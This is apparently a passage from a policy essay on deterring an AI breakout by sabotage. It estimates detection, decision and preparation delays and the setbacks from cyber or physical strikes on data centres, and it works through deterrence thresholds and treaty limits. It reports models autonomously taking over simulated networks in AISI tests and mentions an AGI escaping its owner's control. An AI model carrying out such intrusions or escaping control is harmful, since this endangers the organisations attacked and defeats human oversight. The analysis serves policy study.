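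Estimates of the setback again varied widely. A leaked preliminary assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at a few months. The Pentagon later said one to two years, and the CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities. Inspectors could no longer confirm where Iran kept some 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A hidden copy of a model would play much the same role in an AI dash. By February 2026 the United States was bombing Iran again, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

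A strike on a data centre would need much less preparation than the one on Fordow. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are so large and give off so much heat that their owners can't easily put them underground. A state with suitable missiles in range could probably plan an attack on an ordinary building in weeks. Overcoming distance and air defences is harder, particularly when the data centres are deep inside a nuclear-armed rival's territory.

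### How far AI has shortened the work

AI now does some cyber work in hours. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can take them over unaided. In April 2026 a model took over AISI's simulated network of a small, weakly defended company for the first time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed. That network had stronger security controls, and its designers had left no deliberate way in.

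AISI took five months to design, build and secure that network. GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and in 5 hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run, as Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In February AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete with 80 per cent reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Newer models have already outpaced that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

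A test range is easier to attack than a defended target. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the simulated network and that a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start. In AISI's earlier ranges, setting off alarms had no consequences for a model, whereas a real intruder might be thrown out after the first alarm.

The success of a cyberattack can depend on how the target responds. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes an exercise in which testers from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, broke into two organisations. A water utility quickly isolated the intruders and stopped them, while a government organisation received security alerts and failed to act on them. A leading state during a dash would probably respond more like the water utility, and with better AI than the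 attacker has.

AI has had a more modest effect on attacks outside the laboratory. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The agency found that AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new.

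Faster break-ins shorten only part of the preparation. Suppose an operation takes twelve months, three to gain access and nine to learn the equipment, rehearse and get into position. If AI makes gaining access ten times as fast, the total falls only to 9.3 months. AI can speed up much of the remaining work too, but some delays are outside the attacker's control, such as the wait for the right rehearsal equipment. A fair guess for late 2026 is that a well-equipped state would need several months to prepare serious cyber sabotage against a new and well-defended target, rather than the years it once needed. No public evidence settles how long preparation would take against an AI project.

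### What a setback consists of

Companies can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. They save copies regularly because large clusters of chips break down often. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day, but the machines still spent over 90 per cent of the time on useful training. Sabotage that merely stops a run might therefore delay it by a few hours.

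Hidden damage delays a project longer than damage noticed at once. Suppose a saboteur corrupts a training run on 1 May, the engineers notice on 22 May, and they need a week to find the cause. They go back to the copy saved on 30 April and have lost about four weeks. In MIRI's critique, Abecassis suggests that developers might well notice sooner, since they track a model's performance meticulously during training.

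Abecassis expects attacks on hardware to slow a project without stopping it. The chips may come from several makers and belong to several operators, so no single cyberattack is likely to reach them all, and the owners can limit the damage by switching off the power. It is also hard to hit enough sites with missiles and drones. In the tabletop exercises he knows, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. He had never seen even physical strikes halt AI development in a game, though he admits that the sample is small. (The result also depends on what a game's designers assume about sabotage.) Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a state can rebuild its data centres or move the training elsewhere.

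Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a few very large buildings. They argue that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that powerful states could block them for months or years. A leading state could protect itself, but doing so would take time and slow its research.

The point about concentration is the stronger one for a short breakout. Blocking the supply of new chips does little to slow a six-month breakout that runs on chips already in place, but it matters a great deal after a successful physical attack, because the leading state then needs replacements. Power equipment can be as slow to replace as chips. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large transformer at about two and a half years in 2025, although a government could shorten its wait by seizing one meant for another buyer.

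If sabotage leaves the project with a fraction v of its former pace, and repairs take M months, then

S = (1 − v) × M.

A project that runs at half pace for eight months does four months' work, so it loses four months. This holds even if recursive self-improvement is speeding the project up, because the damage slows every step in the same proportion. The setback is smaller if the project finishes before the damage is repaired. For example, a project with three months of work left needs six months at half pace, so it loses three. Late sabotage therefore delays a project less than the same damage done earlier.

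Destroying half the chips may cut the pace by more or less than half. In Chan and colleagues' equation, the pace depends on research labour raised to the power λ, and AI labour depends on chips. With their value of 1.40 for λ, the pace would fall to 38 per cent, and eight months of repairs would cause a setback of five months. If λ were only 0.5, the pace would fall to 71 per cent and the setback would be a little over two months.

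The value of a short delay depends on the deadline. In a July 2026 war game that CSIS ran with members of Congress, an AI agent playing Beijing disrupted American ports for three to five days during a crisis over Taiwan. A delay that short can matter when troops and munitions have to leave port at once, but in an AI breakout with months left, it would matter mainly if a stronger measure were almost ready.

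### Six months after the Gulf strikes

In March 2026 Iran attacked commercial data centres with drones. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the drones damaged three sites within days of the start of the war, two of them by direct hits. An attacker can evidently prepare and carry out such strikes quickly when the targets are nearby and above ground and it already has the weapons.

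The repairs have taken far longer. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and that firefighting added water damage. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, at first warned of a prolonged recovery and later expected repairs to take months. In mid-September it announced that it couldn't restore data held only in one of its three UAE zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, and AWS gave no date for recovery. The war probably explains part of the delay, since Iran hit the sites more than once and might have hit them again.

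Haranas quotes AWS as saying that most customers had resumed operations in other regions, either from backups or by copying data that was still accessible. The work a data centre was doing can thus recover much sooner than the data centre itself, which can take more than six months.

Whether an AI project could move as easily depends on how many chips it needs. If it already uses most of its country's best chips, too few remain for it to resume elsewhere. A project that uses a tenth of a company's computing power could take over some of the rest, leaving less for paying customers. To cause a long setback in that case, a deterring state would have to destroy much more than the site where the research was running.

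### When six weeks cost only days

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would postpone the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, while other research continued. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, modelled the effect in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay.

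The reason for such a small delay applies to sabotage too. A training run is one part of a research programme, and interrupting it delays the programme only slightly if people and AI systems can do other useful work in the meantime. A deterring state that interrupts a run for six weeks may therefore delay the programme by less than that.

But Anthropic chose the timing and kept all its chips, whereas sabotage comes as a surprise and, if it destroys hardware, slows the experiments and the AI researchers as well as the training. A nearly finished run may also matter more during a dash than in the forecast, particularly if the whole breakout depends on the model that run will produce.

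Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help to build its successors. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model. It is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Sabotage would have to disrupt every new generation to have a comparable effect.

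The ranges below are rough estimates based on these few cases. The preparation times for a physical attack apply to a state that already has suitable weapons in range.

| | Preparation from nothing | Preparation with a current plan and access | Execution | Setback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 6 months to 3 years | Days to weeks | Days to months | Days to 2 months |
| Open cyberattack | 3 months to 2 years | Days to weeks | Hours to days | Days to 6 months |
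| Physical attack | 1 to 6 months | Days | Hours to 2 days | 3 months to over a year, or weeks if other chips can take over |

### Sabotage more than once

A state that can't stop a dash with one act of sabotage might try to hold it back with a series. Suppose each act halts the project for S months and the next takes effect C months after the last. The project then advances by C − S months between acts. If W months of work remain when the first act takes effect, the dash succeeds after

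W × C / (C − S)

months. With six months of work left and an act every four months, the length of each setback makes a large difference.

| Setback from each act | Progress between acts | Time until the dash succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 8 months |
| 2 months | 2 months | 12 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 24 months |
| 4 months or more | None | Never, while the series continues |

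Sabotage can hold back a breakout indefinitely only if each setback lasts at least until the next act takes effect. The interval between acts, C, includes the time leaders spend deciding on the next act and the time needed to prepare it and carry it out. A state can shorten C by having several teams work at once. Three teams that each need nine months can deliver an act every three months if they stagger their work.

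Repeated sabotage is likely to get harder, because the leading state fixes the weakness the last act exploited and spreads its chips over more sites. Each act then takes longer to prepare and has less effect. Suppose a dash has six months to go when the first act halts it for six months, and the second act is ready when work resumes. The second halts work for four months, but the third takes six months to prepare, so the project gets two months of work done in between. The third halts work for three months, and the fourth would take nine months to prepare. The dash succeeds 19 months after the first act, two months before the fourth is ready. Together, the three acts have delayed it by 13 months.

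In July 2020 an explosion wrecked a workshop at Natanz where Iran assembled new centrifuges for enriching uranium, and in April 2021 another cut the power to the enrichment plant. Iran blamed Israel for the second. Intelligence officials told the *New York Times* that restoring production could take at least nine months. Within a week Iran had begun enriching uranium to 60 per cent, closer to weapons grade than it had ever gone. The state leading in AI might likewise respond to the first act of sabotage by using all its remaining chips for the breakout.

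## Adding up the delays and judging whether the threat deters

Adding up the delays shows whether sabotage would come in time. Whether the threat of sabotage deters a dash also depends on what the leading state expects to gain and lose. The example below uses illustrative figures for a deterring state with good sources, much of its preparation done and leaders who already worry about a dash.

| Quantity | Illustrative value | Evidence under the heading |
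|---|---|---|
| Detection lag, D | 8 weeks | How long it takes to notice a dash |
| Decision delay, A | 4 weeks | How long leaders take to decide and authorize |
| Preparation time, P | 6 weeks | How long sabotage takes to prepare and how long its effect lasts |
| Execution time, E | 1 week | How long sabotage takes to prepare and how long its effect lasts |
| Breakout time, B | 104, 26 or 6 weeks | How long a breakout would take |

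If the steps run one after another, the response takes 8 + 4 + 6 + 1 = 19 weeks. If deciding and preparing overlap, it takes 8 + 6 + 1 = 15 weeks.

| Breakout time | Steps in sequence (19 weeks) | Deciding and preparing overlap (15 weeks) |
|---|---|---|
| 104 weeks | 85 weeks early | 89 weeks early |
| 26 weeks | 7 weeks early | 11 weeks early |
| 6 weeks | 13 weeks late | 9 weeks late |

In a two-year breakout, the deterring state could take five times as long over every step and still finish early. It would have time to get second opinions, consult its allies and recover from a failed sabotage attempt.

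A six-month breakout leaves less time for sabotage than the table suggests. If the state escalates through three levels of sabotage, with three weeks between orders, it uses its strongest measure six weeks later than if it had ordered that measure first. When the delays run one after another, this cuts the margin from seven weeks to one. A state that needed six months to prepare a cyberattack from scratch would be nine weeks late, even if it began on the day the evidence arrived.

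A six-week breakout succeeds two weeks before the deterring state has evidence it would act on. Faster decisions and better preparation can't make sabotage come in time, because detection alone takes longer than the breakout.

A fully prepared state could still stop a six-week dash. Suppose it has convincing evidence after two weeks, decides in half a week and carries out the sabotage in another half week. The response takes three weeks, which leaves a margin of three. If every delay were twice as long, the response would take all six weeks and leave no margin.

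These delays would also be hard to achieve. By the simple detection formula, two weeks' notice with one false alarm a year requires about 2 nats of evidence a week, four times the illustrative rate of 0.5. Half a week is also less time than Kennedy's government took to decide in 1962, even with clear photographs of the missiles. (What such readiness would cost is discussed under "What would widen the margin, and what it would cost".)

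### Why typical delays mislead

Suppose D is 4 weeks with probability 1/4, 8 weeks with probability 1/2 and 20 weeks with probability 1/4. Let the remaining steps together take 3, 7 or 15 weeks, with the same three probabilities. The middle value of 7 weeks is the overlapping case from the example. If the detection lag and the remaining delay vary independently, the total response time can take these values, in weeks:

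| | Remaining steps: 3 | Remaining steps: 7 | Remaining steps: 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detection: 4** | 7 | 11 | 19 |
| **Detection: 8** | 11 | 15 | 23 |
| **Detection: 20** | 23 | 27 | 35 |

The central cell has a probability of 4/16, each corner has 1/16, and each of the other four cells has 2/16. The chance that sabotage comes in time is the sum of the probabilities of the cells whose total delay is shorter than the breakout.

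| Breakout time | Response times that are short enough | Chance of being in time |
|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | All except 27 and 35 | 13/16, or 81% |
| 16 weeks | 7, 11 and 15 | 9/16, or 56% |
| 12 weeks | 7 and 11 | 5/16, or 31% |
| 6 weeks | None | 0 |

The sabotage would come too late to stop a 16-week dash in 7 cases out of 16. A planner who looks only at typical values will miss this risk, because those values add up to a response in 15 weeks. The delays can overrun by much more than they can fall short. Detection may take 12 weeks longer than usual, but at most four weeks less. The average response therefore takes 18 weeks, three more than the sum of the typical values.

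The delays probably don't vary independently, however. When a leading state tightens its security, it makes the dash harder to notice and may also lock out the teams preparing to sabotage it. Long delays would then tend to occur together, as would short ones. The delays could also offset each other. An intelligence service that takes 20 weeks to detect the dash may by then have such good evidence that leaders decide within days, and the sabotage teams may have used the time to prepare.

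The next table compares independence with the two extremes. In the first, a short detection lag always comes with a short remaining delay, and a long lag with a long delay. In the second, a short lag always comes with a long delay, and a long lag with a short delay. In both, a middle lag comes with a middle delay.

| Breakout time | Independent | Short with short, long with long | Short with long |
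|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks | 81% | 75% | 100% |
| 16 weeks | 56% | 75% | 50% |
| 12 weeks | 31% | 25% | 0 |
| 6 weeks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When long delays occur together, the chance of stopping a 16-week dash rises from 56 to 75 per cent, because a slow decision does no further harm once detection has taken too long. The same correlation makes the slowest response, 35 weeks, four times as likely, so it lowers the chance of stopping a 26-week dash.

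Uncertainty about the breakout time matters more. Let B be 6, 26 or 104 weeks, again with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is 40½ weeks, longer than the slowest response in the example, so a planner who used the average would expect sabotage always to come in time. The actual chance is 66 per cent. With a 26-week breakout the chance is 81 per cent. A 104-week breakout can raise that only to 100 per cent, while a 6-week breakout reduces it to zero.

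Short breakouts may also be the hardest to notice, because a state that is close enough to finish in weeks can probably do so on machines it already runs. Suppose a breakout takes either 12 or 26 weeks and a response takes either 11 or 23, with each equally likely. Sabotage is late one time in four if the two are unrelated, but half the time if the slow response always coincides with the short breakout.

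### The chance of failure that deters

The leading state has to weigh the chance that sabotage stops it against what it would gain from a breakout. Game theorists have studied similar choices since the early 1960s, when the American arms control agency commissioned work on inspections. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If a ticket costs 3 euros and the fine is 60, the fine is twenty times the fare, so checking one trip in twenty makes dodging the fare as expensive on average as paying it.

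A dash for decisive AI reverses those proportions, since the prize may be much larger than the penalty. Let G be the leading state's gain if the dash succeeds and C its loss if sabotage stops the dash, both compared with not dashing at all. If q is the chance that sabotage stops it, a dash is worth on average

(1 − q) × G − q × C.

The threat deters when this is negative, which means

q > G / (G + C).

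Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state tempted to break an arms control treaty, with q as the chance that inspectors detect the violation. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) is closer to the breakout case because it adds a "critical time" within which inspectors must detect a violation. But the deterring state must also decide to act and carry out the sabotage before the breakout is complete.

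If the gain is three times the loss, C, the threat deters only if the probability that sabotage succeeds, q, exceeds 75 per cent. In a 26-week breakout, sabotage comes in time with probability 13/16. If timely sabotage works 80 per cent of the time, q is 13/16 × 80 per cent, or 65 per cent. The leading state would still gain from dashing, by an average of 0.4 times C. Deterring it would require at least a 94 per cent chance that sabotage comes in time.

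Here "works" means the setback lasts long enough for the deterring state to catch up or strike again. MIRI doubts that merely delaying a rival's dominance would outweigh such a prize.

The same calculation gives the largest prize that each threat could deter.

| Breakout time | In time | In time and works (q) | Largest gain the threat deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104 weeks | 100% | 80% | 4 times the loss |
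| 26 weeks | 81% | 65% | 1.9 times the loss |
| 16 weeks | 56% | 45% | 0.8 times the loss |
| 12 weeks | 31% | 25% | A third of the loss |
| 6 weeks | 0 | 0 | None |

These figures assume that the deterring state's leaders always give the order. If they give it only three times in four, the 65 per cent falls to 49 per cent. They might hesitate because they fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

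A milder threat of retaliation might not deter them. In the Perry World House collection, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller observes that a state losing the race might accept damage to its own AI in order to damage its rival's, as a chess player gives up a rook to take a queen.

A cautious leading state may be easier to deter because, as MIRI points out, it may refuse a gamble that looks good on average. If its leaders give losses twice the weight of gains, the threshold falls from 75 to 60 per cent, and the 65 per cent threat deters them. But MIRI also expects that fear or ambition could make leaders accept risks they would normally refuse.

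Papers also differ on how much a state gains by winning. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and assumes that the second country gets almost nothing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives the second country a positive payoff, because it can still adopt the technology. A state gains less from a dash if it expects to do well even without winning.

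The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in the Perry World House collection, argues that AGI would not free its owner from nuclear deterrence. He argues that even a country with great economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear power, or coerce that power on the matters it cares about most. If Fearon is right, G is modest, so a fairly weak threat could deter. But the deterring state would also have less reason to risk a war, so its threat would be harder to believe.

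### What being stopped costs

Soon after the MAIM proposal appeared, the RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr objected that even a credible threat might not deter, because halting one's own AI programme would entail "essentially the same costs as being the victim of a MAIM attack" (quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja).

This objection concerns C, which counts only what a state loses beyond what it would have lost by holding back. If the leading state has to give up its programme whether or not it holds back, C is zero and the threshold rises to 100 per cent. The state might as well try, even if it will almost certainly fail. Mueller similarly argues that lowering the chance that an attack on an AI project succeeds does little to discourage it if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying.

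Tan reaches a related result about a catastrophe that both sides would share. In the model, an AGI that escapes its owner's control ruins both countries, whichever of them deploys it. A country deciding whether to deploy first therefore expects the same loss from that ruin either way, and making the catastrophe worse gives it no more reason to wait. This result assumes that the rival will deploy if the country doesn't. If waiting would avoid the catastrophe, the danger would be a reason not to deploy first.

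Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Rivals could tie their threats to especially dangerous methods, such as a recursion, and so push the state towards safer ones. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research and reveal its intentions. Rivals could then justifiably consider stronger steps. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe a state expecting all this would pursue dominance regardless of the consequences.

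Much of this reply concerns what happens after deterrence fails. But if the threat is tied to recursion, a state that holds back can keep the rest of its AI, which answers the objection directly. Suppose the state's ordinary AI programme is worth 10 units and a decisive capability is worth 40. The threshold for deterrence then depends on what the red line forbids and how much the sabotage destroys.

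| Red line | Sabotage | Value if it holds back | Value if sabotage stops it | G | C | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids only recursion | Destroys the whole programme | 10 | 0 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Forbids nearly all advanced AI | Destroys the whole programme | 1 | 0 | 39 | 1 | 97.5% |
| Forbids only recursion | Stops the dash but does little other damage | 10 | 8 | 30 | 2 | 94% |

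Rehman and his colleagues are therefore right about a broad ban, while Hendrycks and Khoja have a good answer if the red line is narrow and the sabotage destructive. But a narrow red line around recursion leaves little time to respond, and the most destructive sabotage carries the greatest risk of war. Mild covert sabotage is safer for the deterring state, but it leaves the leading state little worse off than if it had held back.

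Suppose the leading state also has to spend 5 units to protect its dash, whether or not the dash succeeds. G falls to 25 and C rises to 15, so the threshold drops from 75 to 62.5 per cent. That is just below the 65 per cent chance of being stopped, so the dash is no longer worthwhile. But the protection presumably also makes sabotage less likely to work. If it lowers the success rate of timely sabotage from 80 to 70 per cent, q falls to 57 per cent and the dash is worthwhile again.

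All these thresholds assume that a state that holds back is safe from sabotage, which may not be true. Avenhaus shows that false alarms raise the detection rate an inspector needs, because a party that obeys the rules can then suffer a loss too. Suppose the leading state has a 20 per cent chance of suffering equally damaging sabotage even if it never dashes. With a gain of three times the loss, the threshold rises from 75 to 80 per cent. If the state expects such sabotage whatever it does, the threshold is 100 per cent.

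*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds such an outcome in a simple model of the United States and China. If the two countries choose only once, each sabotages the other, although both economies would grow faster if they cooperated. To deter a dash, a state has to convince its rival that it will act against a dash but leave other projects alone.

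### What each side believes

The leading state decides by its own estimates of G, C and q, which may be wrong. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent and the true chance that sabotage would stop a dash is 65 per cent. If the leading state believes the chance is 80 per cent, it holds back, so the threat deters even though the true chance is below the threshold. If the true chance is 90 per cent but the leading state puts it at 50, it dashes and will probably be sabotaged, and both sides face a risk of war that better information would have avoided.

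Each side knows a different part of the margin. The leading state can best judge how long its breakout will take, and the deterring state knows how much it has prepared. Neither can be sure of the detection lag in advance, because the leading state doesn't know which of its secrets have leaked and the deterring state doesn't know which signs it will miss.

The deterring state also can't easily prove that it is ready. If it reveals its access to a network, the owner can shut it out. It can display missiles or announce a red line without losing its ability to act, but those signals may be less likely to convince a rival that it really would. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States might mistake a genuine Chinese threat for a bluff.

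The deterring state's beliefs matter just as much. Suppose it now needs 15 weeks to respond and expects its rival's breakout time to shrink from 26 weeks to 12 within a year. Its threat may work today, but the state has reason to expect the threat to fail next year, so it might attack before any dash begins. Mueller considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to the AGI race, and argues that leaders' expectations of AI matter more for stability than its actual rate of progress. He adds that AI companies, which have strong reasons to impress investors, do more to shape those expectations than the American government can.

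Mazarr likewise thinks perceptions will matter at least as much as reality, but he found little sign that either side expected a sudden decisive moment. According to most of the reports he drew on, Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and thought that using AI mattered as much as having the best model. A government that thinks this way is less likely to attack early and less likely to prepare, so if it changes its mind only after a dash has begun, preparing could take months longer than the six weeks in the example.

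### Delaney's estimate of one in four

Delaney estimates the overall chance that MAIM will slow AI down. He takes the United States as the leading state and China as the deterring state, and gives each of three claims a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% |
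| China then takes action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives 25 per cent, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer.

On the first claim, he expects China to follow American AI closely and to understand it better as its effects spread. But leaders may find speculation about total dominance hard to take seriously, and nuclear weapons might protect China even from superintelligence.

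For the second, he argues that China could not trust American promises about what the United States would do once dominant, because no outside pressure could then enforce them. But China would also fear escalation, and it might prefer to stay close behind by copying American models and so have no need to attack.

The case for the third is that American voters care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominance. China might also offer to restrain its own AI in return, which would make a settlement easier to accept. But American hawks could present any concession as weakness, and the United States might be able to carry on in protected underground data centres.

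All three probabilities are personal judgements, and the product is sensitive to them. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten points would give 15 per cent.

The second claim already includes a six-month delay, so Delaney's figures imply a 42 per cent chance (70 per cent × 60 per cent) of an attack that slows American AI by six months. The 25 per cent is the chance that the United States also backs down. Neither figure includes cases in which the United States never races because it expects sabotage. Delaney recognises this possibility, which would be deterrence in the full sense.

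His estimate also covers more than the 65 per cent in the worked example, which assumes that the deterring state sees the danger and is willing to act. Even if a six-month delay were enough to defeat a dash, a 42 per cent chance of one would fall well short of the 75 per cent needed to deter when the gain is three times the loss. It would deter only if the gain were less than about 0.7 times the loss.

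Delaney doesn't estimate the timing separately, and his case rests partly on a takeoff that lasts months to years. If the breakout took six weeks and China faced the delays in the worked example, it could not act in time, and his 60 per cent probability of a successful attack would fall to almost zero.

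## What would widen the margin, and what it would cost

In the worked example, sabotage comes nine weeks too late to stop a six-week dash, even if the services prepare while leaders are still deciding. States could make up those nine weeks by slowing the dash, by noticing it sooner, or by deciding and preparing faster. Slowing the dash requires the leading state's consent. The deterring state can speed up its decisions on its own, but that raises the risk of attacking a harmless project.

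### Fewer chips

An automated research workforce runs on chips, so a state with fewer chips takes longer to break out. The table's baseline is a six-week breakout and a 15-week response. It uses both earlier values of λ, 1.40 and 0.5, as the exponent linking the number of chips to the pace of research.

| Chips left | Breakout, exponent 1.40 | Sabotage arrives | Breakout, exponent 0.5 | Sabotage arrives |
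|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6 weeks | 9 weeks late | 6 weeks | 9 weeks late |
| Half | 16 weeks | 1 week early | 8½ weeks | 6½ weeks late |
| A quarter | 42 weeks | 27 weeks early | 12 weeks | 3 weeks late |
| A tenth | 151 weeks | 136 weeks early | 19 weeks | 4 weeks early |

Only the deepest cut works under both assumptions. It would also be enormously expensive, because companies serve their customers with the same chips.

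Hidden chips matter more after a cut in chip numbers than before it. Suppose a state with a million chips hides 100,000 and destroys 800,000 of the rest. It then has 200,000, twice as many as its rivals can count. With the higher exponent, its breakout takes 57 weeks, while its rivals expect it to take 151.

### Limits on models

States could also limit how capable AI may become. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues draft a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek needed for R1. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips or their equivalent (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored sites.

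The chip limit helps to enforce the training limit. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower training threshold and about four years to reach the upper one. But 130 such clusters could reach the upper threshold in 11 days if they were perfectly linked, or longer if the connections were slow.

This treaty would stop the breakout time from shrinking but do little to lengthen it, because existing models and chips would stay in use. A state could expel the inspectors and start its breakout with both. The limit would also weaken over time, since better methods get more capability out of the same number of calculations. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on AI methods, which is much harder to police than chips. They admit that their treaty would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors,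 and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

A September 2026 proposal would instead set the limit by breakout time, as the Iran deal did. It would hold permitted AI to a level from which a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The target is that long in order to be confident of at least one year, which is about how long slow institutions need to react. The actual breakout time might be only a third of the intended time, so a limit meant to give one year might give four months.

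That reasoning allows for a threefold error. If a three-year target turns out to give one year, even the slower 19-week response in the worked example leaves a margin of 33 weeks. If a one-year target gives four months, the 19-week response comes about two weeks late and the 15-week response about two weeks early. With the same error, a two-year target, the lower end of the proposed range, gives only eight months, so it doesn't guarantee a year.

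The proposal counts fully autonomous self-improvement as already dangerous, so its deadline falls about where the central range of six to eighteen months begins. A deterring state that missed the deadline might still be able to act during the recursion. But the proposal's author thinks self-improvement is only one or two years away at current rates, so the target would require immediate cuts. It could allow an older model with more chips or a newer one with fewer, and the author's instinct is to destroy at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. If somebody later published a more efficient method, regulators would lower the limits again.

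### Why deletion is hard to trust

Destroying a model means deleting its weights, the numbers that training produces. Inspectors can watch engineers erase one copy but can't confirm that no others exist. When South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs, IAEA inspectors could check its declared uranium against the production records of the plant that had enriched it. Copying a model uses up no material, so inspectors can't account for copies this way.

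Even if a state really deletes its AI model, its engineers still know how to rebuild it. In the twelve-doubling model, a state that has completed eight doublings needs six more weeks to finish. Rolling it back to five doublings would extend that to 18 weeks, and rolling it back to three would extend it to 33. But if the engineers can repeat the lost work in one three-month training run, they can finish the dash in about 19 weeks however far back they start. If they have kept a secret copy, the rollback adds no time.

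Published models also limit how far a rollback can go. The September proposal puts the best models with freely downloadable weights only six to eight months behind the leaders, and nobody can recall them. A cautious deterring state would therefore rely mainly on cutting the number of chips, which inspectors can at least count, and treat deleting models as a bonus.

### Inspectors and earlier red lines

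Inspections could shorten the detection lag from eight weeks to perhaps two, Heinonen's upper estimate for an open breach of the Iran deal. Scher and colleagues propose first giving inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might do some of the monitoring, with fewer visits. If a state expelled the inspectors, its rivals would have clear evidence within a day.

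Requiring every owner to announce each large training run in advance would help in a similar way. An undeclared run would then be a breach whatever its purpose, so leaders could spend less time arguing about what the evidence meant.

A recursion would be harder for inspectors to catch than a forbidden training run. Monitoring under the draft treaty begins by distinguishing training from inference, which means running a finished model. AI systems that do research rely heavily on inference, as do chatbots that serve customers. To tell them apart, inspectors might have to see what the models are working on, which companies and armed forces would resist. In the Perry World House collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are so entangled that verification would expose both economic and military secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies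 that would keep military AI visibly distinct from civilian AI, for example through special hardware. This might make ordinary arms control easier, but it wouldn't reveal a recursion inside a commercial company.

Abecassis, in MIRI's critique, suggests moving the red line earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, because he sees problems with drawing it at the development of models that could automate research. A model trained to program well also gets better at AI research, so that line would catch much ordinary work. Developers also can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they can make it considerably more capable after training.

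Such a line could add months to the margin. Satellites can show a finished roof about 21 weeks before the machines inside start running. If the roof alone is enough evidence, the deterring state in the example needs seven more weeks and can act 14 weeks before the data centre opens. But this works only for new sites. A leading state that already has enough chips would first have to give some up or let inspectors watch them.

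Abecassis acknowledges that the early line would delay some benefits of AI. It would also weaken the threat. In the earlier example, deterrence under a broad ban required a 97.5 per cent chance of failure, up from 75 per cent. Rewards could offset this. If the state received shared benefits worth 9 units for complying and lost them when it dashed, the required chance would fall back to 75 per cent. MIRI's critique suggests studying such inducements alongside threats.

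### Can threats win the transparency they need?

*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't see, and it can't see the breach without the inspections the threat is meant to secure. A state could instead threaten other targets, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. He considers this unprecedented and close to blackmail, and warns that information obtained under such pressure would need very careful checking.

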